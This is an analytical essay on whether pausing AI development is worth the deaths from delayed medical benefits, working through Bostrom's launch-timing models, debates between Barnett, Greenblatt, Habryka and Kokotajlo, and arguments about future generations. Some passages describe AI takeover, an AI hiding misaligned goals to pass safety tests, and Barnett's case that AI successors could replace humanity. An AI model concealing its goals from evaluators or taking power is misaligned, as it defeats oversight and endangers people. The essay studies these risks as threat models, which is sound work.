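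The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the low starting risk. If AI has only a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, no pause can remove more than two points of risk, so a ten-year pause with a death toll equivalent to 8.3 points could not be worth it. If the risk were 20 percent and the pause halved it, the gain would be ten points and the pause would be worth it. Barnett chose 2 percent because the person he was answering had once argued from a risk of at least 1 percent. That person replied that 1 percent had been a deliberately cautious minimum, and that they expected a pause to remove notably more than one point of risk per year. They accepted that if it removed less than about one point per year, and future lives counted for nothing, pausing would be a mistake.

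Barnett's comparison also depends on how good the medicine is. He noted that if new treatments would greatly lengthen life, deaths from old age are comparable to deaths in war in years of life lost. If the treatments prevented only a third of deaths and gave each person saved 10 more years, ten years of delay would do as much harm as about 0.7 percentage points of extinction risk. With Barnett's other numbers unchanged, a ten-year pause that lowered the risk by one percentage point would then be worth it.

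His correspondent, who was in their mid-twenties, also thought slowing AI was very much in their own interest, because they were unlikely to die of natural causes soon. Barnett answered that a 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3 percent chance of dying before 45, roughly the chance he gave of AI killing him in the next 20 years. But AI would not prevent all of those deaths, many of which come from accidents and suicide. The 4.3 percent also works out to about 0.2 percentage points a year, much less than the average death rate for the world's population. Barnett's other answer, that young people have old relatives they care about, is more persuasive.

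### Is 0.1 percent of risk worth a year?

Grace (2025) wrote in *Winning the power to lose* that most people are on the same side in the argument over AI risk, because everyone gains from a great future and from staying alive. Barnett replied in the comments that he often disagreed with people about values as well as facts. Two people could make the same predictions and still disagree about how bad it would be if a slowdown held back medicines that could have saved their ageing parents.

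Logan Riggs, another commenter, argued that since about 1 percent of the world's people die each year, a year's delay is worth it only if it lowers the chance of doom by at least a percentage point. That is the break-even point if medicine would prevent every death, rounded up from 0.77. Riggs added that parents who cared mostly about their young children would happily accept a year's delay for a reduction of a tenth of a point, and possibly a fiftieth. Michael Dickens objected that the one-point threshold is right only for someone who doesn't care at all about people not yet born. Riggs agreed, and said that valuing them would lower the threshold drastically.

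Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said he would wait another year only if doing so cut existential risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, found this threshold very aggressive. He said he would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly took a 0.1 percent risk of extinction to get AGI one year sooner, and guessed that society would accept something closer to 0.01 percent.

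Greenblatt and Habryka had different trade-offs in mind. Greenblatt was assuming that the United States had already delayed AI for years to make it safer. Each further year would bring perhaps a 1 percent chance of a shock, such as a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic, after which less careful people might build the AI. That was his main reason for not waiting longer. If the only drawback of waiting were the deaths in the meantime, he would wait for a reduction of just 0.002 points. Habryka said that the higher figure made sense if it included such shocks.

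For people alive today, a risk of 0.1 percent means about 8 million expected deaths, and a risk of 0.002 percent means about 160,000. Someone who would let tens of millions of people die of disease to avoid the smaller risk must be counting something other than the deaths of people alive now. Greenblatt described himself as mostly a longtermist, someone who gives most weight to the long-run future. The 0.76 percent figure is about 380 times his threshold of 0.002 percent, and most of that gap reflects the value he gives to future generations.

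Barnett thought common sense was closer to one point per year than to 0.1. People and governments spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction, which he took as evidence that they care mainly about people who are alive now. Greenblatt answered that spending also suggests people care less about deaths in old age, because society spends little on research into ageing. He suggested taking the death rate of people in their thirties, about 0.25 percent a year, and halving it because people give extra weight to children, which brought him back to roughly 0.1. Barnett replied that much ordinary medicine helps old people live longer, though it isn't called anti-ageing research, and Greenblatt largely accepted the point.

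Spending is weak evidence for either view, because it doesn't show what people would choose if they knew the odds and had to decide. Governments may spend little on preventing extinction because they think it unlikely, or because each country hopes another will pay. They may spend little on ageing research because they doubt it will work.

Habryka also argued elsewhere that if humanity kept accepting a 1 percent risk of extinction for every year of speed, it would more likely than not go extinct within a century. The chance would be about 63 percent. But the decision about when to launch superintelligence need not recur every year. Once AI had safely delivered the treatments, nobody would have to run the same risk again to get them.

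### How much safety would a year buy?

Estimates of how much risk a year of delay would remove are the weakest part of the calculation. The number of deaths is known to within a few percent, and the preventable share must be between 0 and 100%. But no superintelligence exists yet, so nobody has measured how much a year of research lowers the chance that one kills everyone. The estimates come from judgments about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and they range from almost nothing to several percentage points a year.

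| Who made the estimate | Length of delay | Effect on risk | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | 1 year | Little change from about 4% | Close to zero |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 10 years | From more than 50% to about 15% | More than 3.5 points |
| Greenblatt, in the comments on Grace's post | 2 years, well timed | From about 30% to 15–20% | 5 to 7.5 points |
| Greenblatt, comparing five plans | About 10 years, against almost no effort | From 75% to 7% | 6.8 points |

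Barnett's 4 percent is the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years, while Greenblatt's figures are for AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power against their developers' wishes. Greenblatt guessed, with very low confidence, that half of humanity would die in a takeover, with a one-in-four chance of extinction. Because survivors might also be badly treated, he considered a takeover about as bad for people alive today as the deaths of 60 percent of them. A year's delay would then have to cut takeover risk by about 1.3 percentage points to make up for a year in which AI could have prevented every death. Greenblatt himself put the loss from delay lower, at 0.5 percent of the population per year, and so thought a year was worth it if it removed one-fortieth of a 30 percent takeover risk.

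Barnett, who expects the least from delay, doubted that much useful safety research would happen in a one-year pause, because researchers learn what goes wrong by watching new systems at work in the world, and a pause would interrupt that. Greenblatt, who expects the most, had a different kind of pause in mind. It would begin when AI could do all the relevant safety research itself, and would hold back only further gains in general ability. Companies could keep using the AI they had and learning from it.

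Greenblatt also argued that without a pause there might be hardly any time to learn. AI could go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in less than a year, possibly in less than four months. Safety researchers would then have only a few months with the systems that matter most, and perhaps 7 percent of the total effort would go to safety. A two-year pause might give them ten times as long and raise that share to 70 percent. If progress is that fast, this is a good reason to expect a well-timed pause to help. It doesn't show that the risk would fall by a third or a half, because a hundred times more work could solve the problem or could mostly reveal how hard it is.

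The larger figures also include much more than the effect of time. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) compares futures that differ in political will as well as in the length of the delay. In the safest, strong international cooperation gives researchers ten years and heavy investment in safety, while in the most dangerous, almost nobody makes a serious effort. Some of the 68-point difference between them would come from more spending and greater care, which companies could manage without slowing down as much. Even if AI could have prevented every death in those ten years, the delay would have to account for only about 14 of the 68 points, or a fifth, to justify itself.

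Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said in July 2026 that people would more likely than not lose control of AI if the present race continued (80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). He put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent under his group's plan for a slowdown of about a decade. He thought a decade probably wouldn't be enough if humans did all the safety research, and that success would depend on having large numbers of trustworthy AIs to help with it.

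That plan might also lead to fewer deaths than its length suggests. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI would keep improving for part of that time, and by the mid-2030s it would outperform top human experts. If such AI were good enough to compress a century of medical progress, treatments might arrive about five years late instead of ten. A five-year delay starting in 2030 would lead to the deaths of at most about 4 percent of the world's population. The plan would then be worth it for people alive today even if it lowered the risk by much less than Kokotajlo expects.

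The share of the risk that a delay must remove also depends on how large the risk is. If medicine could prevent every death, a one-year delay would be justified only if it cut Barnett's 4 percent risk by about a fifth, or Riggs's risk of about 10 percent by about a thirteenth. People who think AI is very dangerous therefore need a delay to remove only a small share of the risk. But they may also think the problem is too hard for one more year to make much difference, and then the high risk is not enough to justify a short pause.

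Even after a delay, nobody could easily tell how much it had helped. Kokotajlo pointed out that a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so a dangerous system could pass the same tests as a safe one. If the launch went well, the extra year might have made the AI safe, or the AI might have been safe all along.

A badly designed delay could even increase the risk. Companies and governments would keep building computing capacity during a slowdown, and Kokotajlo warned that if an agreement collapsed, they might resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much. Progress would then be faster than if there had been no agreement, and safety researchers would have less time at the most dangerous stage. To prevent this, his group proposes that countries agree to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. The United States might build its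 new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory.

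## When should superintelligence be launched if only people alive today count?

The break-even figures can show whether one more year of delay is worthwhile, but not how many years to wait. As the wait goes on, safety research has less risk left to remove, while people keep dying of other causes. At some point another year would cause more deaths than it prevents. Several models estimate when that point comes, and the most developed are Bostrom's, which count only the interests of people alive now.

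### Two earlier models

Bostrom cites several earlier attempts to weigh speed against safety. In one from 2021, Damon Binder assumed that humanity runs a small risk of extinction every year from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and that successfully launching a superintelligence would end that risk. The launch is also risky, but becomes less so as safety research continues. In his model, the best time to launch is when another year of research would raise the chance of success by a proportion equal to that year's chance of extinction from other causes.

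If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 percent and research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, humanity should wait until the launch risk has fallen to about 1 percent. A government that cared only about its own survival would be less patient, because a government is much more likely to fall in a given year than humanity is to die out. If it put its yearly risk of falling at 1 percent, it would launch once the launch risk had fallen to about 9 percent. Binder concluded that a new safety technique could increase the danger to humanity if it made a launch just safe enough for a selfish government to go ahead when it would otherwise have waited.

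In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones instead considered how long people should run an AI that makes the economy grow unusually fast but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. They can switch it off at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. Jones found that the answer depends heavily on risk aversion, meaning how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

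How long people should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value to them. Suppose the AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year, with a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, and people value a year of life at six times what they spend in that year. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their welfare, they should run the AI for 40 years, at a total extinction risk of about 33 percent. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent.

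Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. In the second case above, no amount of money could make life more than a sixth better, so money alone could not justify a risk of extinction above one in seven. Doubling everyone's remaining years could justify a risk of up to one in two. Medical benefits are therefore a much stronger reason than economic growth to take risks with AI, at least for people who are already fairly well off.

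*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model. If the economy can also grow without AI, people lose less by switching the AI off, so they should do it sooner. A pause that makes AI safer can raise welfare in the long run, for example when people care nearly as much about the future as about the present.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a risky heart operation. The patient's daily risk of death rises slowly until the operation, which carries a larger immediate risk. When to operate depends on how much the patient fears the risk, how much better they would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. Waiting for a better surgeon corresponds to delaying the launch for safety research.

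Bostrom's simplest model leaves out the waiting and compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, new medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 percent, which works out at an average of 1,400 more years of life. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

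(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97 percent.

The 97 percent limit depends on medicine ending ageing. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33 percent. The 97 percent figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3 percent, which makes each year of life count about 3 percent less than the year before it, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years and 40 are worth about 18, so the limit falls to 44 percent.

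Above all, the number applies only if waiting is impossible. A patient who would accept a 90 percent risk of dying in surgery today should still wait if the risk will fall to 50 percent next month.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets people choose the launch date. Before the launch, everyone has the same yearly risk of death, *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5 percent. After a successful launch the risk falls to *m*₁ = 1/1,400. A launch today would kill everyone with probability *p*₀, and safety research lowers that probability by the same proportion each year. After *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the rate of safety progress (a fall of 10 percent a year means *r* = 0.105). A launch after *t* years then gives the average person this many more years of life:

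*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first part is the time that people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

*T* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years. If this is zero or less, people should launch immediately. The same rule can be put as a threshold: launch as soon as the risk is down to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). This is nearly the same as Binder's rule, with the risk that a person dies in place of the risk that humanity does. Individual people die far more often than species do, which is why Bostrom's thresholds are so much higher.

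The table shows what the formula gives if a launch today would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | None |
| 10% | 18.6% | 0.7 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.8 years |

The best wait is longest when researchers reduce the risk at a moderate rate. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent. If researchers remove 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, a year's wait cuts it only to 19.8 percent, while one person in 40 dies. At 10 percent a year, the first year's wait cuts the risk by 2 points, but each person also has a 2.5 percent chance of dying before a launch that was 80 percent likely to succeed. That is about as bad as 2 points of risk, so only a short wait is worthwhile. At 50 percent, the risk falls by 10 points in the first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the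 third, after which the remaining risk is too small to justify another year. At 99 percent, nearly all the risk is gone within a year, so there is little reason to wait longer. The best wait peaks at about 3.3 years, when the risk falls by roughly a quarter each year.

Higher starting risks justify longer waits, especially if progress is slow. At 1 percent progress, people should launch immediately if the risk is 50 percent, but wait 14 years if it is 80 percent. Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for a risk of 95 percent, but a reader who rebuilt the model found that this was an error and that the formula gives about 31.4 years. If the risk is 99 percent and never falls, people should never launch.

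The same reader wondered whether the launch would ever come, since people who ran the model again a year later might get the same wait. They would get a shorter one, because the risk would have fallen closer to the threshold.

The exact launch date often matters less than the formula suggests. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the average person can expect 1,120 more years of life from an immediate launch, and waiting the ideal eight months adds less than one year. Waiting three years would lower life expectancy by about eight years compared with the ideal date, but it would also cut the risk of extinction from 18.6 percent to 14.6 percent. The reader who rebuilt the model also calculated that people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait 11 years, which would reduce the risk to about 6 percent, and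 still expect to live another 1,008 years.

Bostrom acknowledged that he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, but the choice has little effect on the timing. If a successful launch gave people 200 years instead, the threshold at 10 percent progress would be 15 percent rather than 18.6 percent. In the model, the new medicine arrives on the day of the launch, but this assumption doesn't matter much either. If trials and manufacturing took several years, fewer people would live to benefit, but launching a year later would still delay the treatments by about a year.

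### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three complications, one after another. In the table, each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
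| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting favors a longer wait here because it reduces the value of a successful launch. Most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they hardly count, while death in a failed launch would come immediately. In the last column, discounting changes the best wait from zero to 29 years, so the result depends heavily on how much people care about centuries they can barely imagine.

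A better life after the launch has the opposite effect, because every year of waiting is another year of the worse life. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also becomes a reason to hurry, since impatient people want the better life soon. But a better life can justify only so much risk. At 10 percent progress and a 3 percent discount rate, people should still wait if the risk is above 34 percent, however good life would be afterwards, because the improvement in their chance of getting that life outweighs the delay.

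The last row allows for risk aversion about length of life. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they doubled their remaining years or died at once. His figure for risk aversion comes from studies of how people value longer lives and is fairly mild. Someone this risk-averse would accept the gamble if the chance of winning were about 60 percent. Many people might want much better odds when losing means immediate death, and those who do should wait longer than the times in the table.

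Risk aversion in Bostrom's model applies to years of life, whereas in Jones's it applies to money. A person can have little use for a second million dollars and still want a second century of life very much. Risk aversion therefore greatly shortens how long the AI should run in Jones's model, but only modestly lengthens the waits before launch in Bostrom's.

### Pausing after AGI exists

The models so far assume that safety research progresses steadily and that superintelligence is ready to launch today. Bostrom's more elaborate model has two phases. In the first, developers are still working towards AGI, and safety researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists but its developers haven't yet deployed it widely. Researchers can examine the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress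 in this phase, then diminishing returns as researchers run out of easy problems.

The table shows one of his schedules, with the effect on a risk that starts at 20 percent.

| Period after AGI exists | Yearly rate at which risk falls | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| After that | 2% | Falls slowly |

If AGI were available today, the best pause under this schedule would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. The same lengths recur because progress suddenly slows at those points. The assumptions determine where those points fall, so the result is better evidence for some pause than for a pause of 1.3 years specifically.

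If people could also choose how fast to develop AGI, they should often speed up. Suppose AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. For a starting risk of 20 percent, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which would bring the launch forward by 3.7 years. Building it first helps because a month of research on the real system is worth more than a month on its predecessors. At a starting risk of 80 percent, people should not speed up at all.

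This plan works only if developers pause after reaching AGI. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead of its rivals. That might be long enough for the initial burst of safety work, but not for the year that follows unless the rivals stop too. Developers who hurried to AGI and then felt unable to pause would have given up the research time before AGI and gained nothing in return.

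The best length of pause also depends on the death rate before the launch. If near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause for a 20 percent risk would shrink from 1.3 years to less than seven months. A fall in the death rate would make longer pauses worthwhile.

### Testing before launch

People would probably not know how dangerous the first AGI was. In Bostrom's last model, they initially consider it equally likely that its risk of killing everyone is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time they cut its risk by another fifth. Its chance of failing a test equals its current risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five. One pass is therefore weak evidence of safety, but a very dangerous system will tend to fail repeatedly.

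With tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. On the schedule above, with AGI available today, a system whose true risk was 1 percent would be launched after 1.4 years on average, and one whose true risk was 99 percent after 8.9 years. The average launch would come a little over a year later than without tests, and the average risk at launch would fall from 22.9 percent to 20.6 percent. If research made faster progress in the later years, tests would instead make the average launch about two years earlier and slightly riskier.

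The gains are small partly because Bostrom assumes weak and infrequent tests. But he also assumes, optimistically, that the most dangerous systems nearly always fail them. An AI that hid its goals, as Kokotajlo fears, could pass every time, and developers who trusted the results would launch it sooner than if they had done no tests. Bostrom also stresses that testing helps only if people are willing to hold back a system that fails.

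### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI, then being ready to slow down before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Very long waits make sense only if the starting risk is very high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. Otherwise the best delay is usually a few months or years. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off, many of whom are old or sick, would shorten it further.

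Bostrom adds that none of this is a policy recommendation. Nobody controls the timing of AI, and a real pause could backfire in many ways that the models leave out. Replying to critics online, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that it is his view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and so worth examining by itself.

In *full speed ahead*, Häggström described Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances, and said it had shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Bostrom does often want developers to reach AGI faster. But the description is less fair to his view that they should usually pause for a while once they have built it, which few companies have promised to do for even a year.

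### Too many deaths

The timing models make waiting look worse than it is because they overstate how many people would die in the first years of a delay. Bostrom gets his yearly death rate of 2.5 percent by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left. That would be right if people of all ages were equally likely to die. But most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, so only about 0.76 percent of the world's population dies each year, less than a third of Bostrom's rate. Over ten years, 22 percent of the people now alive would die at the model's rate, whereas UN projections imply about 8 percent.

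The correction makes a large difference. At 10 percent progress, Bostrom's figure means that waiting pays only if the risk is above about 19 percent:

(0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105) = 0.19

With the actual death rate, it pays whenever the risk is above about 6 percent:

(0.0076 − 0.0007)/(0.0076 + 0.105) = 0.06

For a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait then rises from eight months to about 11 years. It rises from 2.6 to 4.3 years at 50 percent progress, and only from 0.8 to 1.1 years at 99 percent. At 1 percent progress, launching immediately is still best.

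Eleven years is slightly too long, because people alive today will age during the wait and die at a higher rate. After ten years, roughly 0.9 percent of those still living would die each year. Allowing for this shortens the best wait to between nine and ten years, still more than ten times Bostrom's figure.

The simple comparison of launching now with never launching doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the 40-year average. The correction also matters less once discounting and a better life after launch are included, because much of the reason to launch early then comes from impatience rather than deaths. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the threshold at 10 percent progress falls from 25 percent to 16. For a starting risk of 20 percent, that changes the advice from launching immediately to waiting a little over two years.

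The threshold also depends on age. At 10 percent progress, an 80-year-old in a rich country would gain from waiting only if the launch risk was above 32 percent, and an American in their thirties only if it was above about 2 percent. Bostrom recognizes that the best timing differs for old and young people, but applying a single death rate of 2.5 percent to everyone gives them all as much reason to launch early as someone well into old age.

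### Unknown rates of safety progress

The formula also needs a rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out. Some modellers use a judgment instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a 12-month pause would bring the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent, then calculates how productive safety research must be for that to happen. Varying this assumption gives productivity estimates from 0.060 to 0.117 a month, and puts the risk under one of the paper's plans for funding safety work between 43 and 58 percent. This is a reasonable way to explore the problem, but the results can't be more reliable than the initial guess.

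People who accept the rest of Bostrom's model could still disagree about when to launch, because estimates of how quickly a slowdown would reduce the risk vary widely. Kokotajlo's figures imply that the risk would fall by about 11 percent a year over a decade, and Greenblatt's imply a fall of 18 to 29 percent a year during a well-timed two-year pause. Barnett expects almost no fall from a one-year pause. With the actual death rate and a starting risk of 20 percent, Kokotajlo's rate would justify waiting about a decade, while Barnett's would justify no wait.

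### Outcomes worse than death

Bostrom's models allow for only two results, a long and healthy life for everyone or immediate death for everyone. One reader objected that a launch could also turn out worse than death. If a few powerful people made superintelligence obey them, they could keep everyone else in servitude forever, and nobody could escape or rebel. The reader thought outcomes like this were a typical result of getting AI almost right.

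Other readers replied that servitude would make no economic sense once machines were better than people at everything, and that most rich people are selfish rather than cruel. The objector answered that powerful people often want to dominate others for its own sake. Another reader suggested that Bostrom had deliberately left out such outcomes, along with the simulation theory, aliens and other topics he calls "arcane". But enslavement isn't exotic, and his list doesn't mention it. Bostrom has said that even his most elaborate model is schematic and leaves out much that is relevant.

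Correcting this omission favours waiting longer. Suppose that half of all failed launches kill everyone, while the other half leave people alive for 1,400 years, as long as they would live after a success, but in conditions as bad as ordinary life is good. A failure is then on average 1.5 times as bad as one that kills everyone, so *p*₀ in the formula must be multiplied by 1.5. At a starting risk of 20 percent and 10 percent progress, the best wait rises from eight months to four and a half years, even with Bostrom's death rate. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97 percent to 65 percent.

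No one knows how likely such outcomes are, and a pause might not make them less likely. Safety research that makes AI more obedient could even increase the danger from the people it obeys.

### The dispute over footnote 21

Bostrom usually treats the probability of catastrophe as the chance that everyone dies. In footnote 21 he adds that it could, more generally, be the expected share of the population that dies when superintelligence is launched. A reader argued that this remark undermines the whole approach.

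On the simple model, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is barely acceptable, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years, slightly more than 40. By the same arithmetic, it should be acceptable to kill 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous. The reader added that for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the gamble is worse than the massacre, because the massacre would leave survivors who could have children.

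Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under certain assumptions. It was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, and it ignores risk aversion and how benefits are distributed. He also said there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences were the same. And although a lottery would give everyone the same chance, people who care about equal outcomes may object that it would leave some people dead and others with immensely long lives.

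The first reply is correct, but as the reader pointed out, it doesn't defend the later models. If the starting risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic timing model is when there is still a 32 percent chance that everyone dies. A massacre with the same expected death toll would kill about 2.6 billion people so that the rest could live much longer. Bostrom's point about inequality explains why someone might prefer the gamble to the massacre, since either everyone gains or everyone dies, but only if they give little weight to whether humanity survives.

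Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress is more awkward for the case for speed than he acknowledges. If it matters morally, deaths in a failed launch are worse than deaths from disease during a delay, because the people who launched the AI would have killed the victims. His formulas treat the two kinds of death as equally bad. Anyone who uses the distinction to reject the massacre should also give more weight to deaths from a failed launch, which would justify a longer wait.

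## What changes if future generations count?

Bostrom's timing models leave out future generations. On the impersonal view, which counts the welfare of all possible future people, the loss from extinction would go far beyond the 8 billion people now alive, because nobody could come after them. A year's delay would still lead to the same number of deaths among people alive today, but the loss would be a tiny fraction of the loss from extinction.

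### Astronomical waste

The best-known version of this argument is Bostrom's own. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how much humanity loses by putting off the settlement of other stars. Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers have outlined but not built, the resources around each star could support about 10⁴² computer operations a second. A human brain needs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer, so the number of human minds that computers could run at once is

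10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each mind lived for a century, every century of delay would lose 10³⁸ lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a person could exist on a computer, he also gives an estimate for biological humans. If each star could support 10 billion of them, delay would lose more than ten trillion lives a second.

These are lives that would never begin, not deaths. Bostrom assumes they would be worth living, because most people think lives today are, and a civilization able to reach other stars could probably make life at least as good. People who give priority to preventing suffering may disagree. One of them, discussing Bostrom's later work, thought a badly organized civilization had even less reason to launch superintelligence, because things could go wrong on such a large scale.

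Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though by this argument reaching the stars one second sooner would do more good than any charity. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could last for one billion, a year's delay would take away a billionth of its future, while extinction would take away all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 1 percent of a billion years, or 10 million years. Bostrom therefore says that reduction is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

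This comparison depends on how long humanity would last, not on how large its population would be. If the future population were a trillion times smaller, delay and extinction would each mean a trillion times fewer lives lost, so the ratio between the two losses would stay the same.

| How long humanity would otherwise last | Break-even for one year of delay |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.1 points |
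| 1 million years, typical for a mammal species | 0.0001 points |
| 1 billion years | 0.0000001 points |

For people alive today, the break-even is up to 0.76 points. The table leaves out people who would die waiting for treatment, but adding them changes little if the future is long. Suppose 62 million people die during a year's delay and each loses 1,400 years of life, for a total of 87 billion years. A population of 8.2 billion that lasted for a billion years would live about 8 × 10¹⁸ years. To break even, the delay would then have to cut the risk by about one in 100 million, which is ten times the figure without these deaths but still tiny. Someone who counts future people equally can regard the 62 million deaths as a terrible loss and still think that very small gains in safety outweigh them.

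Bostrom used the phrase "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but according to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the term, later writers usually use it to mean the loss from extinction.

### Does faster progress improve the long run?

People who want faster AI often argue that science and economic growth have made life much better, so getting more of both sooner would be very valuable. Christiano (2014), an AI safety researcher, agreed in *On progress and prosperity* that this holds for the next 100 years, and perhaps the next 500, but thought the argument failed for the long run because progress has limits. An economy that grew by only 0.1 percent a year would be about 10⁴³⁴ times larger after a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10⁶⁸ atoms. At some point progress will nearly stop, and people born long afterwards will be about equally well off whether it stopped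 in 2500 or 2600.

Christiano imagined replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The nineteenth century would have been a better time to live, but afterwards the same things would have happened 100 years sooner. To change the long run, people would have to change the order of events, for example by learning to solve problems before they gain the power to create them. He considered the order about ten times as important as the overall speed of progress. He wrote that faster AI would greatly benefit the present generation, but that understanding where AI was heading was probably more important. He found this painful to argue, because slower growth would come at the expense of people alive today and their children.

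One reader objected that some dangers, such as asteroids or hostile aliens, could arrive whether or not humanity is ready, and that a more advanced civilization would have a better chance of surviving them. Christiano put the chance of such events at less than 0.01 percent a year. The reader replied that even that rate would add up to about 10 percent over 1,000 years. That is a good reason not to pause for 1,000 years, but a five-year pause would add less than 0.05 percent to the risk.

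In 2024 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, argued that faster progress could even be harmful. He imagined a burst of progress that put everything, from science to moral attitudes, one year ahead. If humanity will end on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, the burst would replace a year at today's quality of life with a year at the much higher quality of the final years. But progress might itself cause the end, for example through a weapon that destroys any civilization that invents it. Then the end would also come a year sooner, and nothing would replace the skipped year. Ord compares this to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

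Ord doesn't conclude that progress is bad. If humanity's final years would be ten times as good as the present, speeding up is worthwhile on average when the chance that the end date is fixed exceeds 10 percent. He complains that people who study progress seldom consider what will end humanity, though the answer could reverse their conclusions.

An AI pause would hold back AI while safety research, politics and ordinary medicine carried on, unlike the delay in Ord's model. Ord uses the term "differential progress" for speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others, and thinks it may be good even if speeding up everything is bad. A pause would help in this way only if safety research kept advancing while AI didn't, which Barnett doubts would happen.

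Ord's model also measures how well off people are on average and in total, not what happens to particular people. If a delay gave humanity an extra year at the end, that year would not help patients who had died waiting for a cure.

### Would AI successors make up for the loss?

In 2025 Barnett argued that the reasoning in "Astronomical Waste" fits an asteroid but not AI. A large enough asteroid could destroy all complex life, whereas AI systems that killed or overpowered humanity would still exist afterwards and could settle the galaxy. If they had experiences or preferences, their lives might be as valuable as human ones. Barnett thought human extinction would be a disaster for everyone alive at the time. But every generation dies and is replaced, and he saw no clear impartial reason to think AI successors would be much worse than human ones.

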